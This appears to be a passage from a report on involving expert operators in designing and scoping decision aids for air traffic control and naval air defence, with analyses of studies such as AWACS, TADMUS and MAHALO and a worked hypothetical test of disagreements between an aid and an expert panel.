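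When experts really do have different policies, averaging their weights can produce a policy that none of them holds. In this example, one officer gives speed a weight of 0.8 and doubt 0.2, and another does the reverse, so averaging gives both factors a weight of 0.5.

| Contact | Speed | Doubt | First officer's total | Second officer's total | Total with average weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
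| A | 9 | 2 | 7.6 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 5.5 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The first officer would examine A and the second would examine B. An aid with the average weights would recommend C, which neither of them would choose. Averaging actions can be worse. If half the controllers in a group would turn an aircraft 20 degrees left and the other half would turn it 20 degrees right, the average action is to keep flying straight into the conflict.

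Averaging makes more sense when experts are estimating the same fact. If five forecasters give different probabilities that a storm will grow, their errors will partly cancel out, and the average will usually be closer to the truth than a typical forecaster's estimate. But when two officers differ because they care about different things, their differences are not errors that averaging can cancel. A designer can check for this problem by plotting each expert's weights before combining them. If the weights form separate clusters, as preferred separations did in the MAHALO trials, the average may fall between them and represent no expert.

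Sometimes one side of a disagreement is wrong. In *Pilots’ decision-making during unstabilized approaches*, Salvan, Marois and colleagues (2022) wanted to build an assistant from a policy shared by a group of pilots. It would help when the aircraft is not properly set up to land and the crew may need to abandon the landing and try again. They cite a 2017 study by Reynal and colleagues in which half of the pilots persisted with a landing they should have abandoned. A model of such a group could learn the mistake as easily as the correct decision, and a vote among the pilots would be tied. The designer would need a safety standard that does not depend on what pilots usually do.

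## Does involving experts before automation is built make it work better?

The most convincing test would be to have two groups of designers build the same decision aid with the same budget, time and technology, but only one group would work with subject-matter experts from the start. Operators who had helped neither group would then use both aids for the same task, and researchers would measure how well they performed and which aid they liked.

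It is easier to compare a new aid with whatever operators already use, but this can make experts seem responsible for improvements that any competent redesign would have made. Suppose operators score 60 out of 100 with an old system, 72 with a new one designed without experts and 75 with a new one designed with them. A study that tested only the old system and the expert-designed one would find a gain of 15 points, though only 3 of them came from involving experts.

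Even those 3 points might be luck if each new system came from a single group of designers, because some groups are better than others. If systems from equally well-advised groups vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 7 points. Researchers would need many groups of each kind to detect a 3-point difference reliably.

Experiments like this are very rare, partly because few organisations will pay to build a system several times. Some systems never get a proper test. Claims that digital mission support helps military teams decide faster and better often lack appropriate scientific testing, according to Salmon, Stanton and colleagues (2010) in *Decisions, Decisions ... and Even More Decisions*.

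Experts who join before the design is settled can influence which tasks the aid handles and which criteria it uses. If they first see it as a working prototype, they can still improve the layout or adjust a threshold, but changing the aid's purpose may mean starting again.

### A new display for weapons directors

A US Air Force project from the early 1990s comes fairly close to this standard. It studied weapons directors on AWACS radar aircraft, whose job is a little like air traffic control. Each director watches a section of airspace, sends friendly fighters to intercept hostile aircraft, and makes sure some fighters are always ready while others refuel or return to base. Directors also have to listen to several radio channels, and they can easily become overloaded in heavy traffic.

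In *Designing for Performance*, Klinger, Andriole and colleagues (1993) first interviewed weapons directors about particular incidents, using the critical decision method. They looked for common themes in these accounts, sketched possible displays, and settled on 11 recommendations. They then tried the new interface in two pilot studies before the main test. The project took about ten months and cost about $300,000.

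In the main test, 17 weapons directors carried out simulated air defence missions with both the current interface and the new one. They had an average of 1,180 hours' experience with the current interface after qualifying but only four and a half hours' training on the new one, which put the new one at a considerable disadvantage.

Participants still performed better with the new interface. A skilled weapons director, who didn't know which interface was in use, rated sessions with the new one more than 25 per cent higher. Participants also shot down more enemy aircraft, wasted fewer missiles and kept the enemy further from the forces they were protecting. All these differences were statistically significant. Fewer enemy strikes succeeded and more fighters refuelled in the air instead of returning to base, but the researchers describe these results only as trends.

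Participants reported a higher workload with the new interface. Klinger and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliarity, and participants often complained that a few more hours of practice would have made them much smoother. The researchers also suggest that the true workload was lower, because participants reacted faster to alerts on the screen. But participants could have reacted faster because the new alerts were easier to see. Only a longer trial could show whether the extra workload would have disappeared with practice.

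The outcome measures are a particular strength of this study, because whether a missile hits doesn't depend on what the designers and their experts believe about good practice. The main weakness is the choice of comparison. AWACS aircraft had been in use since the early 1970s, and the most important update to the display in 20 years had been the addition of colour, so almost any careful redesign might have helped.

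Klinger and colleagues contrast their method with earlier upgrades that changed whatever seemed most obvious or added the latest technology. They did not build an upgrade of that kind for comparison, probably because of the cost. At $300,000 each, four displays designed with experts and four designed without them would have cost $2.4 million. The missing comparison is one reason to want an independent replication, and another is that the company leading the project was testing its own method.

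### TADMUS: eight Navy teams

The US Navy's Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme developed a decision aid for a ship's commanding officer and tactical action officer, who decide together how to deal with possible threats. An explicit aim was to present information in a way that minimised differences between how the officers think and how the aid was designed to respond (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996, *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*).

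Experts contributed to it in several ways. Researchers first analysed how officers worked, and found that 87 per cent of the information exchanges used to assess a situation were attempts to match events to something familiar, while another 12 per cent were attempts to construct a story explaining events that did not fit. They also watched experienced teams use the existing equipment in simulations. Officers confused contact numbers such as 7003 and 7033, remembered a descending aircraft as climbing, and sometimes kept their first assessment of a threat regardless of what they learned later.

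People with long experience of command also advised on the design throughout. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison call their involvement extensive in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*. Officers who tried early versions said they wanted to see the raw data before deciding to fire, so the designers made it available for every contact. The designers also chose to leave as much of the decision as possible to the officers. The aid showed an aircraft's height and distance over time, the planned responses and when each would be useful, and the evidence for and against treating the aircraft as a threat.

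Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, tested the aid with eight expert teams. Each team worked through two simulated peacekeeping missions with its current displays and two with those displays plus the aid. The missions included many aircraft in a short time, some of them highly ambiguous. The researchers varied the order of the missions and gave each team training and two practice runs.

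| Measure | Result when teams had the aid |
|---|---|
| Critical contacts identified early and midway through | Significantly more |
| Critical contacts identified late | About the same |
| Timely defensive actions against imminent threats | Significantly more |
| Warnings given, or radar aimed at a contact | No difference |
| Spoken exchanges of basic sensor data | Significantly fewer |
| Share of conversation about critical contacts | Slightly more, but not significant |

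The early gains are useful, because a commander who recognises a critical contact sooner has more ways to respond. The result on warnings is harder to interpret. The researchers had expected teams with the aid to take provocative actions later. When they found no difference in the number of these actions, several experts argued that warnings were a poor measure, since a commander with a clear picture might rightly hold back. That is reasonable, but if good judgement can lead a commander either to warn or to hold back, the number of warnings cannot show whether the aid worked.

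Some of the statistics are also fragile. The test on exchanges of sensor data is barely significant (p ≈ 0.047), and its 15 degrees of freedom imply 16 pairs of observations from eight teams. Observations from the same team are probably related, so the test may make the result look more certain than it is. Morrison and colleagues also say the aid increased commanders' confidence and reduced their workload, but their paper contains no measurements of either.

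This comparison is further from the ideal than the Air Force's because the aid was added to the old displays instead of replacing them, so teams with the aid also had more information. Nobody could tell how much of the improvement came from the extra information and how much from the experts' advice about what to show. The researchers did not have the resources to test each part of the aid separately.

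Experts also decided which contacts were critical and whether the teams had acted correctly, which is a sensible way to score a task that has no answer key. But if these experts shared a blind spot with those who advised the designers, the test could not have revealed it. The Air Force's count of missiles that missed does not have this problem because it doesn't rely on expert judgment.

### What early advice missed

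One part of the TADMUS aid compared each contact with typical values for threats and non-threats, and used coloured squares to show which values fitted. This feature followed more directly than most from the research on how officers think, since most of their assessments involved matching what they saw to something familiar. But the officers in the trial didn't like it or use it as intended, and the designers dropped it from the next version.

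The same panel also let officers slide a cursor over a square to see details of an aircraft's electronic signals, which they would otherwise have had to request from a colleague. Hutchins and colleagues report that officers liked this, and teams asked fewer clarifying questions about such signals during the trial. The officers apparently wanted the facts but preferred to do the matching themselves. A designer can correctly identify how experts think and still be wrong to assume that they want a machine to do that part of the thinking for them.

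The trial exposed another problem that the early advice had not prevented. The new display was not linked to the map, so an officer who selected an aircraft on one could not see it highlighted on the other. Teams with the aid asked just as many questions about where contacts were as teams without it. Officers often asked for the two displays to be combined, and the next version did this.

Officers also asked for a longer list of priority contacts and for the ability to override the aid's priorities and threat assessments. The next version listed 18 contacts instead of 10. It showed the age of each alert instead of the time it occurred, so officers no longer had to work out the age themselves, and it let them adjust when the aid would recommend each response. These examples are a good reason to consult experts late as well as involve them early, because people noticed the problems only when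 they used the aid for a task.

Designers can also receive good advice and not act on it, at least for a while. Rummel (1995), in *Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System*, assessed early designs for the interface, drawing on long interviews with air defence officers. Liebhaber and Feher list several recommendations from that work, including using a wider range of data for the list of priority contacts and showing the evidence for an assessment without relying on letters and numbers.

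The version that followed the 1996 trial still ranked contacts with what Morrison and colleagues describe as a "fairly simple algorithm", which experienced personnel later found too simple. In the trial itself, officers found the mostly textual parts of the aid harder to use than the others. Both complaints closely resemble the earlier recommendations. The designers may have had good reasons for the delay, such as limited time or data, but a project can involve experts extensively and still give them little influence over a particular feature.

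The ranking was also the part of TADMUS where a mismatch of weights was most likely, because it combined the evidence and put the contacts in order, while most of the rest only displayed information. The trial's good overall results are therefore better evidence that experts can help design a display than that they can help design an algorithm that makes recommendations.

The officers told Liebhaber and Feher's team that they had less confidence in a numerical threat rating, because a number implied more precision than such a subjective judgement could have. They preferred the words high, medium and low. An engineer would probably learn this only by asking, and might otherwise expect a more precise rating to be more helpful.

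Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1998) acknowledged in a later account of the same trial, *Implications of Decision Making Research for Decision Support and Displays*, that significant work remained on how to design such systems and train people to use them.

### A list that changes what officers do

Experts can also influence operators in ways nobody intends. The TADMUS aid listed possible responses to each aircraft, and the designers considered making the list more specific. For example, once the aid had classified an aircraft as probably commercial, it could show only the responses that suited a commercial aircraft. This would reduce clutter, but it might also lead officers to overlook the other responses.

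In *The Impact of a Response Management Tool on Air Warfare*, St. John (1998) tested this with 16 US Navy officers. The officers looked at pictures of eight situations for up to 15 seconds each and said what they would order. The aircraft was probably commercial in five situations and probably hostile in three, but all eight aircraft were behaving somewhat provocatively.

Each officer saw every situation with three versions of the list. Subject-matter experts had compiled the full version from the battle orders of Navy ships. The specific version showed only the first five responses, all defensive, when the aircraft was commercial, and only the remaining ones when it was hostile. The third version showed the full list but used colour to mark the responses suited to the type of aircraft. St. John told the officers that the lists were only suggestions and they could order anything or nothing.

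The officers nevertheless tended to choose responses from the list they saw. Their orders for the commercial aircraft depended strongly on which list that was (p = 0.0001). The list made no significant difference to their orders for the hostile aircraft, although an earlier experiment by St. John and a colleague had found an effect for both types of aircraft.

Officers who had served as commanding officers or tactical action officers were influenced about as much as less experienced officers. The estimated difference was close to zero, though with only eight people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest one.

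The lists changed only what the officers ordered, not how threatening they thought the aircraft were. St. John concluded from this that a list works by directing attention to certain options. The experts who write a list therefore influence which responses its users consider. If they leave out a response that is needed only once a year, even experienced officers may fail to think of it when it is needed.

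Officers made similar choices whether or not the full list was marked with colours. Designers could therefore indicate the experts' preferences without narrowing the operators' choices, but the colours had little influence even when the marked responses were better.

### Dimming the less threatening aircraft

The decluttering experiment by St John and colleagues is further from the standard of proof, because it compared a display with an algorithm to one without. The algorithm dimmed the symbols of aircraft it rated as less threatening. The 27 experienced Navy users could still see every aircraft and had to decide for themselves which ones needed a response.

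Users responded to threatening aircraft 25 per cent faster with dimming than without it, and 25 of the 27 preferred it. The benefit was greatest for threats towards the edges of the display. Users spot-checked the algorithm's ratings rather than simply trusting them, and dimming had very little effect on which aircraft they judged to be significant threats.

That last result does not mean that users agreed with the algorithm's ranking. Because they kept checking, they might have judged the aircraft the same way whether or not they agreed with the ranking. To measure agreement, researchers would need to ask users to rank the aircraft themselves and compare their rankings with the algorithm's.

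Even a crude ranking can save time. Suppose one of 30 aircraft on the screen is a threat, and a user examines them one by one. Without help, the user will examine 15.5 aircraft on average to find the threat. Now suppose the algorithm dims 20 aircraft, and the user looks at the 10 bright ones first. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the threat is among those 10, the average falls to 7. If the chance is only 50 per cent, the average is 13.

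Dimming slows the average search only if the chance is below one in three, when the algorithm does worse than picking 10 aircraft at random. But if the algorithm wrongly dims a threat, the user will have to check an average of 20.5 aircraft to find it instead of 15.5, and will find it only by continuing to look at the dimmed symbols, as the Navy users did.

A difference in weights therefore does much less harm in an aid of this kind than in one that issues advisories. If the algorithm gives too much weight to speed, the user looks at a few fast airliners first and then moves on, without having to accept or reject anything. This suggests that designers can sometimes reduce the harm from a mismatch by giving the algorithm a smaller job, without first getting experts to agree on the right weights.

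The algorithm's threshold still matters because it determines how many aircraft the display dims. Feher's *GeoPlot Declutter Interface Usability Evaluation* describes an experiment that compared a standard display with two decluttered ones, and a medium threshold with a high one. Trying out different thresholds with users is a form of late consultation. It may be a better way to choose the threshold than an early interview, because officers would find it hard to say in the abstract how threatening an aircraft should be for its symbol to stay bright.

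### Observing users, or giving them control

Designers can also take account of how people work without consulting them. In a warehouse field experiment published in 2022, Sun and colleagues used packers' behaviour to predict where they would depart from an algorithm's instructions, and changed the instructions accordingly. Because the packers were not asked to help design the algorithm, the experiment cannot show that consultation works, but it does show that designers with enough records have an alternative.

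Behaviour alone may not reveal why people depart from an instruction. Suppose packers often use a larger box than the algorithm recommends. They may know that the contents are fragile, or they may be in a hurry and find a larger box easier to fill. An algorithm that learns to recommend larger boxes will match what packers do in both cases, but the company would probably want larger boxes only for fragile contents. A short conversation with a few packers could distinguish the two reasons.

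WeBuildAI, a 2019 project on allocating donated food, went much further than consultation and let stakeholders set the algorithm's weights. This design makes the algorithm less likely to conflict with their stated priorities. It does not settle what to do when stakeholders disagree, or guarantee that an allocation they consider fair will also be efficient.

Studies of participation need to measure these kinds of success separately. In their 2008 meta-analysis of user participation in developing information systems, He and King treated attitudes and productivity as separate outcomes. People may like a system because they helped to design it, or because it gives them less to do, and neither is a reason to expect better decisions. In the AWACS trial, the weapons directors performed better with an interface that they found more demanding, so a survey of workload alone would have favoured the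 old interface.

### Tools that experts helped to build and operators still ignored

Involving experts in design does not guarantee that operators will use every function. Controllers helped to shape URET, the US conflict-detection tool, yet its users largely neglected the conflict alerts. The controllers' contribution may have improved the functions that people did use, such as route changes, but this is a guess because nobody built a version without it. Designers may ask experts how a function should look without ever asking whether they need it.

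The designers of CORA, the European tool modelled on controllers' own strategies, drew more on controllers but found that individual controllers preferred different kinds of solution. Involving more experts would have revealed this disagreement sooner but not removed it.

More recent projects have not filled the gap in the evidence. Kent and colleagues' air traffic control agent, with its library of expert strategies, has so far had only preliminary walkthroughs. But software like this makes a proper comparison easier, because a team can copy most of it instead of building two systems. Engineers could write a second library without consulting controllers and put it into a copy of the agent. Controllers who had helped with neither library could then work with both versions, without knowing which was which.

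## How can experts set the scope of automation?

Experts give more useful answers to specific questions than to broad ones such as "Should we automate conflict resolution?" Before designers build a decision aid, they and the experts need to agree on which parts of the task it will do, which criteria it will use, which situations it will leave to the operator, and when it will give advice. They should also agree on what evidence would make them change these decisions.

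Experts don't need the final say on every point. Controllers know best what information they rely on, but airlines pay for the fuel and regulators set the minimum separation. Writing down who decides each question helps prevent a programmer from unknowingly settling a dispute about priorities when choosing weights.

### Dividing up the task

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives designers a way to decide which functions to automate and how far. It divides a task into four stages, each of which designers can automate to a different extent.

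| Stage | What software could do in air traffic control | A question for controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Collect positions, routes and weather reports | What do you rely on that never reaches the software? |
| Analysing it | Predict which aircraft will come too close | How far ahead is a prediction useful to you? |
| Choosing | Rank possible turns or recommend one | What makes one safe turn better than another? |
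| Acting | Send the instruction to the aircraft | What must a person confirm first? |

Dividing automation into stages lets experts say more precisely what they object to. A controller who doesn't want software to choose turns may still want it to predict conflicts. The US Navy display that dimmed less threatening aircraft, for example, automated nothing beyond analysis.

Parasuraman and colleagues proposed judging each division of work between people and automation mainly by how it affects people's mental workload and awareness of the situation, and whether it makes them complacent or causes them to lose skills. The automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action were secondary criteria. They also stressed that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, so experts need to consider the job that would remain.

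The stages matter because an error in one can carry through to the next. In *The Human Side of Automation*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) describe how the US Army's Patriot system successfully engaged Iraqi ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode while operators monitored it. The system also made an unacceptable number of attacks on friendly forces, which Hawley and colleagues attribute to misclassified radar tracks. Misclassification is a failure of analysis. If the software also chooses the response and carries it out, a wrong label can lead to a launch unless an operator notices in time.

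The FAA's *Automation*, a 2003 chapter of design guidance, requires an active role for users and limits software to suggesting a preferred action when a task involves more uncertainty and risk. It also advises against automating only part of a set of actions that people have learned to perform together, because this brings no advantage and may make people perform worse. An experienced operator would probably recognise such a set, but a designer working from a list of tasks might not.

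David Kaber has questioned how useful this kind of model is to designers. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others could address some of those concerns. For scoping, the model is most useful as a checklist of places where designers could draw a boundary, but experts still have to help decide which boundary suits the task.

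### Criteria and exclusions

Some of what experts value can go into a cost function after all. For an experimental aid, IJtsma, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support*, began with controllers' best practices, such as turning the slower of two crossing aircraft behind the faster one. Their aid compared four possible turns using

C = *w*₁*t* + *w*₂|Δψ| + *w*₃*d* + *w*₄*v* + *w*₅Δ*N*

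Here *t* is the time until the two aircraft are closest, Δψ is the size of the turn, *d* is the distance between the aircraft at that time, *v* is the airspeed, and Δ*N* is the change in the number of pairs heading for a conflict. The first term is a proxy for monitoring, since a controller can be sure a conflict is over only when the aircraft start to move apart. The researchers adjusted the weights separately for crossing, overtaking and head-on conflicts until the aid's choices came close to the best practices.

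Experts should also say which considerations must never be traded off against others, however much fuel a solution saves. Designers can then treat these as constraints, like minimum separation, instead of including them in the weighted sum.

The FAA lists situations in which designers should not use a decision aid. These include cases where the solution is obvious, one option is clearly better than the rest, there is too little time to act on advice, or the user has no authority to decide. The list also includes tasks at which people excel, such as adapting to something new.

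That last exclusion is hard to program because software may not recognise that a situation is new. Experts can help by naming signs that the software can detect. For example, they might agree that the aid will stop recommending turns when a pilot declares an emergency or a runway closes.

### When to give advice

IJtsma and colleagues tested how readily their decision aid should step in. The participants were 18 students and staff at Delft University of Technology, none of them professional controllers. As they managed simulated traffic, the software counted their decisions that created new conflicts. It began recommending turns after one, two or three such decisions, depending on the setting. If a participant didn't accept or reject a recommendation within 15 seconds, the software carried it out.

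The analysis covered 16 participants. On the most sensitive setting, they created about eight new conflicts on average. This was significantly fewer than without advice, but the software created only three when it ran alone. Participants accepted roughly 85 per cent of the recommendations across all settings. However, their workload ratings did not improve significantly, and they often complained that the advice interfered with their own plans.

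Some participants had deliberately put two aircraft on conflicting courses to solve a more urgent problem, intending to turn one of them again later. The software rated this as a poor decision. Its weights reflected best practice, but it had no information about what the participant planned to do next, so better weights would not have removed the disagreement. Still, the participants' plans were not always safe. The only time in the experiment that two aircraft came too close was after a participant had rejected a recommendation.

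IJtsma and colleagues conclude that software may be more useful for combining information than for making decisions, unless it can better infer people's intentions. *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, the guidelines from the MAHALO project, suggests that software could also avoid clashing with operators by giving advice before they have decided what to do.

To follow that guideline, designers need to know when operators decide. Records show when a controller turned an aircraft, but the controller may have chosen the turn a minute earlier. Designers could pause a simulation at different points and ask controllers whether they have a plan yet. If most controllers have a plan within 40 seconds of a conflict becoming visible, a recommendation at 60 seconds will usually arrive too late to help them form it.

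### A disagreement test on 200 cases

Experts can use a prototype to check their decisions about scope against real cases. Suppose designers take 200 past conflicts that they did not use to build the aid, and ask five controllers who did not help design it to solve each one independently. The controllers see only the information available at the time, not the aid's answer or what happened afterwards. If at least four choose the same kind of solution, that becomes the panel's answer.

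In this invented example, the aid and the panel agree on 150 of 200 cases. In five of the other 50, the panel has no answer because fewer than four controllers agreed. For the remaining 45, where the aid and the panel disagree, the designers add any information that the controllers used and the aid lacked, then run the aid again. It now gives the panel's answer in 20 of them.

An independent reviewer examines the last 25. In 10 of them, the panel's solution fails a safety requirement or depends on overlooking something, and the controllers accept this when they see it. In the other 15, both solutions are acceptable, and the aid and the panel weigh their advantages differently. (A real test would probably also find plain software faults, which designers should simply fix.)

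| Reason for the disagreement | Cases | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| The aid lacked information | 20 | Supply the information or narrow the scope |
| Different weights | 15 | Decide whose weights should apply, or let operators adjust them |
| Expert errors | 10 | Train operators and keep the aid's advice |
| Experts were split | 5 | Show the alternatives without recommending one |

Missing information can call for either a technical change or a smaller scope. Suppose another computer system already held the missing weather report in 12 of the 20 cases. The designers can fix those by connecting the two systems. In the other eight, the controller had learned about turbulence from a pilot by radio. The aid cannot process those conversations, so its scope may need to exclude such cases.

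If all eight cases occurred near storms, the designers could stop the aid from recommending turns there. But if 30 of the 200 cases were near storms, operators would also lose its recommendations in the other 22. The designers could reduce this loss by letting the aid keep predicting conflicts near storms, since prediction may not need the missing reports. They should also make the display show that the aid has not considered pilots' weather reports.

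For the 15 differences in weights, someone has to decide whether the experts' priorities should prevail. The controllers can explain why they prefer less monitoring, and the airlines can say how much the extra miles cost. *Learning for Air Traffic Management* recommends that an aid look for the best solution but take the operator's preferences into account where appropriate, and explain any solution that goes against them.

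If the designers change the weights, they need to run all 200 cases again. New weights might make the aid agree with the panel in 11 of the 15 cases but reverse six of the original 150 agreements, for a net gain of only five. The designers would then need to test the new weights on fresh cases, because they chose those weights to fit these 200.

The 10 expert errors are a reason not to change the aid's advice, because designers who aimed for perfect agreement would teach the aid to repeat them. If seven of the errors involve the same oversight, such as misjudging a slow aircraft, training could address it directly. If they are unrelated slips, training may do little, and a timely warning would be more useful.

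With the new weather data and the new weights, the aid would agree with the panel in 167 cases (150 plus 12 plus 11, minus 6). The panel would be wrong in 10 of the 33 remaining disagreements, or about 30 per cent, up from 10 of 50, or 20 per cent, before the changes. An operator would then have more reason to look again when the aid disagreed, though the aid should still yield or offer a choice in most of these cases.

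When experts disagree, a single recommendation would wrongly suggest a consensus. The aid could instead show two solutions and their effects, unless the organisation has a reason to require one of them. Disagreement can also complicate experts' judgements of how well an aid performs. *Critiquing* (1996), a doctoral thesis about software that checks doctors' plans for treating injured patients, found a statistically significant relationship between the judges' agreement with each other and their agreement with the software. A low score may therefore partly reflect how contentious a case is.

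Two hundred cases give only rough estimates. If 15 of them involve different weights, the true share in similar traffic is plausibly between about 5 and 12 per cent. For the five split cases, the range is about 1 to 6 per cent. These estimates are precise enough to show that missing information deserves early attention, but not to predict how many arguments about priorities a control centre will have in a year.

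The 150 agreements also need some checking, because the aid and the panel may have made the same mistake. A reviewer could examine a random sample by the same standard as the disagreements. Designers can also add rare emergencies, but should report them separately so they don't distort the estimates for ordinary traffic.

### Letting operators adjust the weights

An aid's decisions may continue to differ from its operator's for good reasons, particularly when priorities change during a shift. Designers can then let the operator change the weight the aid gives each goal. Clare, Cummings and colleagues tested this in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (2012). Thirty students and researchers each supervised four simulated unmanned vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones.

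The software planned the vehicles' tasks. Ten participants could not change its priorities. Another ten could choose one priority at a time from a list of five, such as covering more ground or saving fuel, and the last ten could choose any combination. Chosen priorities usually had a weight of 1, and the others 0.05. Each participant completed one 20-minute mission with fixed instructions and another in which the instructions changed every five minutes.

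Being able to change the weights made no significant difference to overall performance, measured by the area searched, the targets found and tracked, and the hostile targets destroyed. People who could choose several priorities were better than those with fixed priorities at updating the identity of unknown targets when new intelligence arrived. They also rated their own performance and confidence highest, although their overall performance was not measurably better. They were no more satisfied with the software's plans than the other groups were.

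Letting participants choose only one priority worked less well. They changed their choice an average of 28.3 times per mission, compared with 12.4 for those who could combine priorities. Three of them destroyed a hostile target when the instructions forbade it, and nobody in the other groups did. This is a warning sign but weak evidence, because if three violators were distributed at random among three groups of ten, all three would be in the same group about 9 per cent of the time. However, the single-choice group found more targets in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when finding them was the main aim.

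Clare and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Forest and colleagues, in which six people planned missions with similar software. The version without adjustable weights produced the best plans, as measured by mission time and the value of the targets, but participants preferred the version that gave them the most control. They had also considered risk and other factors that the scoring left out, so some of their lower-scoring plans may have been better by their own criteria.

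Neither study shows that adjustable weights lead to better decisions. Clare and colleagues say it is still unclear whether their participants simply set the weights better than the designers had. An organisation that adopts such controls could record the settings and limit how far operators can move each weight. It could then check whether a controller's preferred setting reduced monitoring as expected, and how much extra fuel it required.

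### Commenting on the operator's own solution

A critiquing system, or critic, examines a solution the user has proposed and points out possible problems. DRDC, Canada's defence research agency, describes critics as well suited to open-ended tasks for which designers cannot supply complete knowledge, and to users who are unwilling to hand over the decision. Operators work in their own way, and an unfamiliar method need not trigger a criticism as long as the software detects no problem with the result.

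The best evidence comes from blood banks, where medical technologists identify antibodies in a patient's blood that could react with donated blood. *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) reports an experiment in which technologists who worked with a critic misdiagnosed significantly fewer cases than those without decision support (p < 0.000005), though there were only four test cases.

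That experiment showed that a critic was better than nothing. Guerlain, Smith and Obradovich (2020) describe a pilot study in which 32 certified technologists used software that either completed parts of the analysis on request or criticised the analysis as they did it themselves. The version that completed parts of the analysis led to 29 per cent more errors. This fits what happened to the pilots and clinicians who started from a computer's route or partly marked notes, although one pilot study of one task cannot show that critics are generally better.

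A critic also has to distinguish errors from unfamiliar priorities. In the 200-case test, a critic that commented whenever its solution differed from the panel's would comment on up to 50 cases, only 10 of which involved an expert error. If it commented only when a solution seemed to break an agreed requirement, it might comment 12 times and be right eight times. It would miss two errors, but operators would find two in three comments useful instead of one in five.

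Experts may therefore contribute most to a critic by listing what counts as a mistake. They need to be strict about what goes on the list, because if it includes "uses more fuel than necessary", the critic will flag every controller who takes a longer route to avoid monitoring.

Critics also need something to comment on, so their help may come late. To address this, the software in *Critiquing* assesses a doctor's plan before the doctor carries it out, even with only partial information. In air traffic control, this might mean asking controllers to enter a turn on the screen before giving it to the pilot by radio. This step would take time, and a controller in a hurry might skip it.

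### Showing the limits without recommending a solution

Designers can also show which actions are safe and let the operator choose among them. The ring of conflict zones in Westin's experiments and the MAHALO trials works this way.

Suppose the ring leaves open headings between 12 and 40 degrees to the right of an aircraft's course. A controller who wants to save fuel can choose 12 or 13 degrees, while one who wants to stop watching the pair of aircraft can choose 25. The display suits both without containing either controller's weights. In the 200-case test, it could avoid the 15 disagreements about weights and the five split cases because it would not recommend anything.

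The display would help less with the other groups. If it lacks a report of turbulence, it will show a rough route as open. It might prevent an expert from choosing a heading that leads to a conflict, but not from choosing a safe one that wastes 20 miles. A busy operator must also still think of a solution. *Learning for Air Traffic Management* notes that controllers short of time would generally rather receive any workable solution than study layers of information.

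According to the same guidelines, controllers in the MAHALO trials seemed to appreciate the display and could use it to form their own solutions or adjust the recommended one. However, both the MAHALO trials and Westin's experiment with trainees combined the display with advice, so they cannot show whether controllers would decide better with the display alone than with a recommendation or a critic. A direct comparison of all three would be worth doing.

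### Official guidance

Aviation authorities already expect developers to involve users to some extent. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to document how they collect end users' input and take it into account. Reviewers can use this record to see whether the input changed anything. For example, it would have to include the rejected recommendations about TADMUS's threat ranking and the reason they were rejected.

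The FAA's 2003 chapter recommends involving users in design ("should") but requires developers to test a new system with representative users in a realistic setting before introducing it ("shall"). It recommends early involvement because users' input is essential for defining what information the system must provide. It neither recommends nor requires that developers settle the weights with users.

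The chapter also recommends that decision aids fit users' strategies and expectations, while allowing automation to perform a task differently from how people do it by hand. These recommendations are compatible if an aid uses criteria that operators recognise but searches for solutions differently than they would. They conflict when operators would not expect the better solution, and the chapter gives no rule for choosing between them.

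### How scoping goes wrong

The experts who take part may not represent the people who will use the aid. Suppose 30 per cent of controllers strongly prefer changing an aircraft's level to turning it. A random panel of four has a 24 per cent chance of including none of them, and a panel of eight has a 6 per cent chance. The contrast between Lisbon and Malmö in the CORA trials suggests that a larger panel won't help if a manager picks all eight from the same control centre. Designers need people from different centres and shifts, including some who dislike the idea of the aid.

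Experts may also limit automation to protect a habit or a job. A controller might argue that software should never recommend changes of level because these require judgement, while also worrying that such software would reduce staffing. The worry is reasonable, since sectors with URET were staffed by a single controller more of the time. But if the controller presents it as a safety requirement, nobody can test it or negotiate over it properly. Designers can ask for past cases in which the proposed automation would have done harm, while managers and unions discuss staffing separately.

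Even representative and disinterested experts know only the job as it is now. Hawley and colleagues describe how air defence operators went from controlling engagements directly to supervising automated systems, a role that nobody yet understood well. An expert on the old job could not have said from experience what a supervisor would need to see. Designers can reduce this problem by having experts try a rough simulation of the new job before setting the criteria, and by treating the experts' first answers as provisional.

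Finally, an organisation may never revisit the scope after introducing the aid. Experts and designers can prevent this by agreeing in advance what would trigger a review, such as a major software update, a change in staffing or an unusual number of disagreements. If operators normally disagree with the aid in 33 of every 200 cases, the count will usually vary between about 23 and 43 by chance alone, so a count of 50 would justify an investigation.

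A count of 10 would too, because operators may have started to accept advice without examining it. Their decisions aren't an independent check if they see the aid's answer first. The organisation could repeat the 200-case test each year with recent cases and hide the aid's answers until the panel has decided. Including some operators who have only ever worked with the aid would show whether they resolve conflicts as the original panel did.
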